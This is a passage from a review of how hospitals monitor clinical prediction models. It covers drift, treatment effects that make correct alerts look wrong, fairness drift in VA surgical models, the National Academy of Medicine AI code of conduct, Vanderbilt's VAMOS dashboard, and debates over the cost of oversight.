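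Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so they could not say whether the model's predictions had become worse. Davis, Walsh and Matheny were less cautious in 2022, when they cited the Finlayson letter as documenting drift that had forced a hospital to deactivate a commercial tool. The alert counts support the narrower conclusion that a model can place an unmanageable burden on staff whether or not its predictions have become worse, and that a hospital needs someone with the authority to switch it off quickly.

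### When a correct warning looks wrong

Successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues raised this problem about recalibration, but it affects all monitoring based on patient outcomes. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the problem with a published hospital model. As they made treatment after an alert more common and more effective, the model's apparent AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions had not changed.

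An invented example shows why. A model flags 100 of 1,000 patients and correctly estimates that each has a 40% risk of deterioration. Before the hospital turns on the alerts, none of these patients receives preventive treatment. Afterwards, all 100 receive it, and it prevents three-quarters of the expected cases.

| | Without alerts | With alerts and treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
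| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| Share of all cases that the model flagged | 69% | 36% |

The alerts have kept 30 patients from deteriorating, but the model now seems to overestimate risk fourfold. Recalibration would lower the flagged patients' predictions from 40% to 10%. If the hospital sends alerts only above 20%, the alerts and the treatment they prompt will stop, and 40 of the next 100 such patients will deteriorate.

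Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that estimates what would have happened without the model:

true predictive value = observed predictive value − (*E* / *A*)

*A* is the share of patients flagged, here 0.10. *E* is the change in the overall outcome rate that the alerts caused, here a fall from 5.8% to 2.8%, or −0.03. The formula gives 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, the correct value. A real hospital cannot observe the 5.8% rate, so it must estimate *E* from the effect of the treatment and the number of extra patients who receive it. If it estimated that the treatment lowered risk by 20 percentage points instead of 30, the corrected value would be 0.30, and the model would still appear to have drifted.

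The method recovered the true values well in simulations, but it depends on knowing the treatment's effect, which is hard to estimate from records because doctors treat sicker patients more often. It also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, and to models that make one prediction per patient or hospital stay and influence care only through alerts. Hospitals could instead withhold alerts from a random group of patients and measure the model's accuracy in that group, but this may deny those patients useful care.

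As early as 2019, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh wrote in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* that the more effective a model and its treatments are, the faster the model will seem to degrade. They warned that refitting may not be the best response and recommended including treatments in the model while continuing surveillance. Ansari and colleagues object that this works only if the model accounts for everything that influences both treatment and outcome. Otherwise, because sicker patients receive treatment, the model may learn that treatment is a sign of high risk, and its predictions will look even more exaggerated.

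In 2022 Davis, Walsh and Matheny still listed the problem as unsolved, and the 2024 framework does not discuss it. The Vanderbilt papers therefore identify the danger but offer no tested way to avoid it. This matters most for responsive maintenance, where automated updates could undo a model's benefit without anyone noticing. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* describes a simulation in which a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, after a single retraining. A mortality model created after the hospital had introduced a kidney injury model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, so one successful tool can also distort the data used to build another.

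A model can also harm patients while its accuracy stays stable. If doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model predicts will die, more of those patients will die, and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that such a model can keep good discrimination despite the harm, while a drop in discrimination may be a sign of better care. The records of overrides and patient outcomes that the National Academy chapter recommended would help a hospital tell these cases apart.

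### Language models and product safety

Matheny has extended the case for monitoring to large language models, which generate text and can extract information from clinical notes. In *Opportunities and Challenges in the use of AI and ML in Healthcare*, an undated webinar presentation whose newest material is from 2023, he warned that ChatGPT's accuracy varied as its developer revised it, and noted that it performed poorly on questions about events after its training data ended.

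Matheny returned to the subject in a 2024 paper in *JAMA Network Open* on using language models to monitor the safety of drugs and devices, the field in which he began. In a December 2024 talk, *Opportunities and Challenges in the use of Large Language Models*, he suggested that language models could detect adverse events in records and combine information from many sources. The risks he listed included invented output, sensitivity to the wording of instructions and a lack of evaluation. He also warned that stable estimates of performance are hard to obtain when models keep changing.

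One study he presented shows that such estimates also depend on the source. A language model identified the main cause of death on fundraising pages with 95.9% accuracy, close to the 97.9% for humans. When asked for every cause, it was 56.4% accurate, compared with 93.3% for humans, though it reached 96% on obituaries.

His evidence for changes over time came from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found in 2023 that ChatGPT had improved on some tasks and become worse on others within months. Those versions are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how much current models vary. They still illustrate how a vendor can change a model while the hospital's task stays the same, which is a different problem from dataset shift. A hospital could detect such changes by rerunning a fixed set of cases with known answers after each update, but it would need recent cases to detect dataset shift.

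Matheny disclosed in the December 2024 talk that he was part of a patent filing for a framework covering "algorithm drift, fairness, and self-correction". He may have a financial interest in hospitals adopting automated maintenance. That is a reason to seek independent tests of the framework, but it does not undermine the finding that models drift, which the EuroSCORE and CAN studies support independently of his work.

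## Fairness, a national code and monitoring at Vanderbilt, 2025 and 2026

In 2022, Davis, Walsh and Matheny listed fairness drift, in which a model's performance changes unevenly across groups of patients, as an open problem. Davis, Dorn and colleagues, with Matheny as last author, measured it in a national population in *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025).

### Fairness drift in VA surgery

The study covers 1,739,666 surgical cases at VA facilities between 2013 and 2023. The team used the 2013 cases to build three random forests, which predicted death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They based the predictors on the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator and left out race and ethnicity. They then tested each model every quarter from 2014 to 2023, both in its original form and with updates.

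The team updated the models using its own drift detector and updating test, and allowed recalibration but not refitting. It applied both tools only to the patient population as a whole, as hospitals usually do. Over the ten years, the team recalibrated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

Davis and colleagues defined fairness as the gap between two groups on a given measure, with zero as the ideal. They compared women with men, and Black patients with White patients. Their measures included the integrated calibration index and accuracy, which is the share of patients whom the model places on the correct side of a risk cutoff (8.8% for readmission).

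Some gaps existed from the start. In 2013 the models were 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men. But sensitivity, the share of patients with a complication whom the model flags, was 14 points lower for women in the readmission model and 18 points lower in the pneumonia model. Women had fewer complications, so a model could flag fewer of them and be right more often overall while missing a larger share of those who had one.

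The study was mainly about how such gaps change. The table shows three results that point in different directions.

| Model and measure | Groups compared | Original model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy | Women and men | Gap grew | Gap returned to about its 2013 size |
| Pneumonia, accuracy | Black and White patients | Gap grew, because accuracy fell faster for Black patients | Accuracy improved for both groups, but the gap remained |
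| Pneumonia, calibration | Women and men | Gap shrank, because calibration worsened for men and held steady for women | Gap stayed roughly constant, so in later years it was wider than the original model's |

However, updating also reduced the readmission model's overall sensitivity to below its 2013 level, so the model missed more of the patients who came back to hospital.

The third result shows a weakness in judging fairness by gaps between groups alone. The original pneumonia model became "fairer" only because its predictions got worse for men. Updating the model reversed much of that decline and so reopened the gap. A hospital that considered only the gap would keep the original model, even though the updated one was better.

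The same model can also look fairer on one measure and less fair on another. In the original pneumonia model, the calibration gap between women and men narrowed while the accuracy gap widened. The paper's results section reports that updating had no effect on the accuracy gap, but its discussion says that updating eased some of the drift. The statistical test supports the results section.

### Why one update can affect two groups differently

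About nine in ten cases were men (1,580,989 men and 158,677 women), so an update fitted to the whole population will mostly reflect men. Davis and colleagues think this imbalance probably explains the pneumonia result.

An invented example shows how it could happen. Suppose a model is used for 910 men and 90 women and predicts an average risk of 10% in each group. The men's true rate has fallen to 8%, while the women's is still 10%. The model predicts 100 cases, and about 82 occur. Recalibrating for everyone lowers the average prediction to about 8.2%. This nearly removes the error for men but makes the women's predictions 1.8 percentage points too low. The overall observed-to-expected ratio is now 1, so a monitor that pools all patients won't detect this error.

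The VA result was milder than this. Updating improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men than for women but did not clearly harm women. Still, the example shows why a good overall figure is weak evidence about a small group. If a model drifts only for women, the detector may also take a long time to flag it, because nine-tenths of the incoming data will still look normal.

Updating the model separately for each group requires enough patients in each one. The test period included 145,559 operations on women, or roughly 3,700 a quarter across the VA. About 1% of all patients died within 30 days, and the rate for women was lower, so a quarter would include fewer than 40 deaths among women nationally and might include none at a single hospital.

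Davis and colleagues call the work exploratory. They could not study patients who were neither Black nor White because there were too few in each quarter. They ran many statistical tests without a formal correction for multiple testing, although they used a stricter threshold than usual. Some gaps between two groups are unavoidable when their outcome rates differ and the model uses one cutoff for both. The study measured only the models' performance, so it cannot show whether fairness drift changed anyone's care.

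The paper concludes that hospitals should decide in advance what fairness means for each model and how much overall performance they would give up for it. It also calls for detectors and updating methods that account for fairness, but provides neither. It did not test separate updates for each group.

### The national code of conduct

Two months later, the National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) brought Matheny's case for continuing oversight to a national audience. He was one of its four editors. Its 21-member author group included Embi and executives from Microsoft, Google, Philips and UnitedHealth. Because Matheny was an editor, the code is evidence of what he supports, but no particular sentence can be assumed to be his.

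The National Academy of Medicine's code has ten principles and six commitments. Under the fifth commitment, "Monitor Performance", everyone involved is to monitor AI and "openly and comprehensibly share methods and evidence" of how well it works and how it affects health and safety. The commitment to share goes further than most of the Vanderbilt papers, which concentrate on what a health system should do with its own models.

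The code also divides the life of an AI system into five stages: design, data management, development, implementation and maintenance. Monitoring belongs mainly to maintenance, along with user feedback and decommissioning, the removal of a tool that no longer works or that nobody needs. But preparation for monitoring starts in the design stage, when designers choose measures of success and plan how to collect the data for them. The National Academy of Medicine gives two reasons for the maintenance stage: care and record-keeping change, and the tool itself may change the outcomes used to judge it. In the second case, successful treatment can make a correct warning look wrong, a problem the code mentions without offering a solution.

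The longest chapter assigns work to each group. The table gives the main tasks related to monitoring.

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Developers | Build monitoring tools and channels for complaints; disclose performance; support recalibration and decommissioning |
| Health systems and insurers | Monitor continuously; tell users about changes; adjust or withdraw tools; report harms as well as successes; watch for staff relying too heavily on AI |
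| Researchers | Develop monitoring methods and study unintended consequences |
| Federal agencies | Possibly publish performance data in a public registry, as the government already does for clinical trials |
| Patients and advocates | Press for plain-language information, similar to a nutrition label, and for reports of bias and harm |
| Quality and safety experts | Act as independent auditors |

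The National Academy of Medicine says that hospitals "should" set up continuous monitoring, but it words most of its suggestions for federal agencies less firmly, as things they "could" do. For example, it suggests that the VA's health service, Matheny's other employer, could openly share the data, algorithms and performance figures of the AI it uses.

The code is voluntary. The National Academy of Medicine does not expect organisations to adopt it wholesale and describes it as a "touchstone" for checking their own rules. It presents the views of its individual contributors and is not a formal consensus position of the Academy, as Korsen (2025) notes in the Academy's news release, *AI Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine Presented in New NAM*. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) took up the code quickly, announcing in July 2025 that it would use it in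 its work on medical devices, though it also called the code "a non-binding resource" (AAMI, 2025).

Matheny told Vanderbilt's news office that the code offers "essential guideposts for all stakeholders, from developers to clinicians to patients". His remarks, which HealthExec's *Healthcare AI now* reprinted, addressed ethics and the needs of patients in general terms and did not mention drift or maintenance.

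Guideposts may not be enough to change what hospitals do. When the Academy asked for comments on a 2024 draft, most respondents found it clear and relevant, but only about half thought it sufficient to focus attention and action on the problems ahead. The final version adds the lists of tasks, but still leaves the work on standard measures of safety and quality to agencies, researchers and accrediting bodies. It gives no figures for how often a hospital should check a sepsis model or how much drift should make it stop using one.

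### VAMOS at Vanderbilt

Vanderbilt is trying to put continuous oversight into practice with VAMOS, the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System, led by Embi and colleagues. Embi (2024) presented it to a federal advisory committee on health IT as a combination of organisational processes and a dashboard.

Matheny did not co-write the VAMOS design paper, *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025), but three of its 13 authors, Davis, Walsh and Embi, have written with him about maintaining models. In a May 2025 talk, Embi (2025) presented the four-part maintenance framework he had published with Davis and Matheny, then introduced VAMOS. This is good evidence of a common approach, but it does not show that VAMOS is Matheny's project.

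The designers first held nine design sessions with the system's intended users, including clinicians, hospital leaders and technical experts, and made early prototypes. After building a working version, they interviewed eight more people and revised it. Specialists then reviewed it for usability problems. Salwei and colleagues settled on a performance overview with summaries that expand for more detail, and a separate page for each model. They found it hard to design for teams spread across a health system, whose members have to notice a problem and then work together on it.

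By 2026 the dashboard tracked accuracy, precision, drift and fairness, as well as how staff responded to alerts. Users can set limits for acceptable performance. When something looks wrong, the responsible teams can investigate the cause, correct the model, notify its users or pause it. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* describes a demonstration in which Embi showed the page for Cornelius, Vanderbilt's model for predicting readmissions.

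Getting someone to act on a problem may be harder than detecting it. Susannah Rose, who works on AI governance at Vanderbilt and co-wrote the design paper, said in *Beyond Deployment*, an interview for the digital medicine society DiMe, that a dashboard is of little use if "nobody's doing anything with it". Vanderbilt therefore assigns responsibility for following up and looks for the root cause, which may be a person misusing a sound model. Rose gave the hypothetical example of a kidney model for very sick intensive care patients whose results also appear in outpatients' records. The number could falsely reassure a doctor, who might then delay treatment. Vanderbilt had already seen with its suicide risk model how much a model's results can change when it covers different patients.

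VAMOS, which now stands for Vigilant AI Monitoring Operations System, has since spread beyond Vanderbilt. The university licensed it for release as open-source software, and early adopters have formed a collaborative. The health systems Embi listed include the University of California, San Francisco, Oregon Health & Science University and Mass General Brigham. Embi hopes members will learn from each other's patients. A hospital with more Hispanic patients, for example, might discover a problem with a shared model before Vanderbilt had enough cases to see it.

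This could help with the small numbers that limited the fairness study, provided members use the same model and measure it the same way. The collaborative is working on common metrics with help from the standards organisation HL7. But Embi described the software as "clearly at a 1.0 version". The design study established what users wanted from a monitoring system. It did not test whether VAMOS catches drift earlier or makes patients safer.

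### Monitoring at Stanford and Kaiser Permanente

Stanford Health Care has published a comparable account, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (2025). Its teams track whether a system still runs properly, produces accurate output, and benefits patients and clinicians. Each tool has its own plan, which specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must respond, and how. The Stanford approach therefore starts from the decisions that measurements could affect, such as whether to modify or retire a tool. VAMOS can support the same decisions, but public descriptions of it give more detail about the display than about what action each result should prompt.

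At Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system and insurer, monitoring led to the correction of an AI tool that drafts clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Clinicians reported that the tool worked inconsistently when the conversation was not in English. Kaiser tested those cases separately, confirmed the problem, paused the tool for them and had the vendor fix it. Andrew Bindman, Kaiser's chief medical officer, described the case in Healthcare Innovation's *AI Code of Conduct Addresses Patient Engagement, Performance Monitoring* (2025).

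The first warning came from users, the source that Davis, Embi and Matheny treat as a last resort. The warning concerned one group of patients, and average performance across all visits might not have revealed the problem. Kaiser could keep the tool and stop using it only where it failed.

### Cost and proportionate oversight

All of these organisations are large, and most hospitals have far fewer resources. Rose said that most American health systems lack the infrastructure, money and expertise to monitor AI properly after launch. In the same Healthcare Innovation article, Bindman warned that inconsistent AI standards could be especially burdensome for organisations with limited resources, which are among those with the most to gain from AI. According to HealthExec, researchers led by Leo Anthony Celi of MIT also warned that continuous monitoring may exceed regulators' capacity.

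Monitoring fairness adds to the work. The VA study's table lists 54 initial gaps, covering nine measures for each of two pairs of groups in each of three models. A hospital that checked all of them every quarter, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, should expect to investigate nearly three false alarms a quarter even if nothing had changed.

The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank that favours market-based health policy, has proposed a narrower approach that concentrates surveillance on unpredictable, higher-risk devices. This would direct staff time to where a failure would do the most harm. Requiring hospitals to monitor a scheduling tool as closely as a sepsis alarm wastes effort and may discourage small hospitals from using helpful software at all.

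How well this would work depends on what counts as unpredictable. If the word covers only software that changes itself or gives variable answers, the proposal would miss most of the drift that Matheny's group has documented. The 2017 kidney injury models, for example, drifted even though they were fixed and always gave the same output for the same input. Risk is a better basis for setting priorities. But a policy for devices could also leave out models that health systems build themselves, such as the VA's CAN score, if regulators do not class them as devices.

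In their reply, Matheny and his co-authors accept part of Paragon's case. The National Academy of Medicine states that higher-risk tools need heavier surveillance, and Matheny had co-written similar advice in the Academy's earlier book. But low-risk tools are not exempt under the code, which requires that "All AI should be monitored for performance", including any AI that monitors other AI. The main answer to the cost is automation, which would let a small team cover many models. The code also recommends tools that are cheap to run, and the National Academy of Medicine lists incentives and support for poorly resourced organisations among its priorities. Small hospitals could also benefit from pooling their data, as the group suggested earlier, and from Embi's decision to release VAMOS as open-source software.

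These positions differ less than they seem to, because Paragon's proposal concerns where to concentrate surveillance, while the code mostly covers what organisations should do voluntarily. A regulator could concentrate on dangerous devices while hospitals ran a simple check on everything else, such as the observed-to-expected ratio, which someone without training in data science could calculate in a spreadsheet.

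Even that check has limits in a small hospital. If a model predicts 20 cases of pneumonia, chance alone could easily produce anything from 11 to 29. The hospital would need about 100 expected cases to distinguish a real 20% shortfall from chance. At the VA's pneumonia rate of 2.3%, that means more than 4,000 operations. Free software and better-trained staff would not solve this. Pooling data across hospitals would help, but it could hide a fault that affects only one of them, such as a disconnected data field.

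Matheny and his co-authors leave several practical objections unanswered. The code does not estimate what monitoring costs or specify who should pay for it, beyond a general call for incentives and support. It sets no minimum programme for a hospital with no data scientists, and does not address whether such a hospital should stop using a model it cannot monitor. Automation only partly solves the staffing problem, because people still have to investigate alerts and check the automated monitors. The group also has no study comparing patients' outcomes under full monitoring with those under a cheaper, risk-based programme, which a hospital would need to decide how much monitoring is worth paying for.
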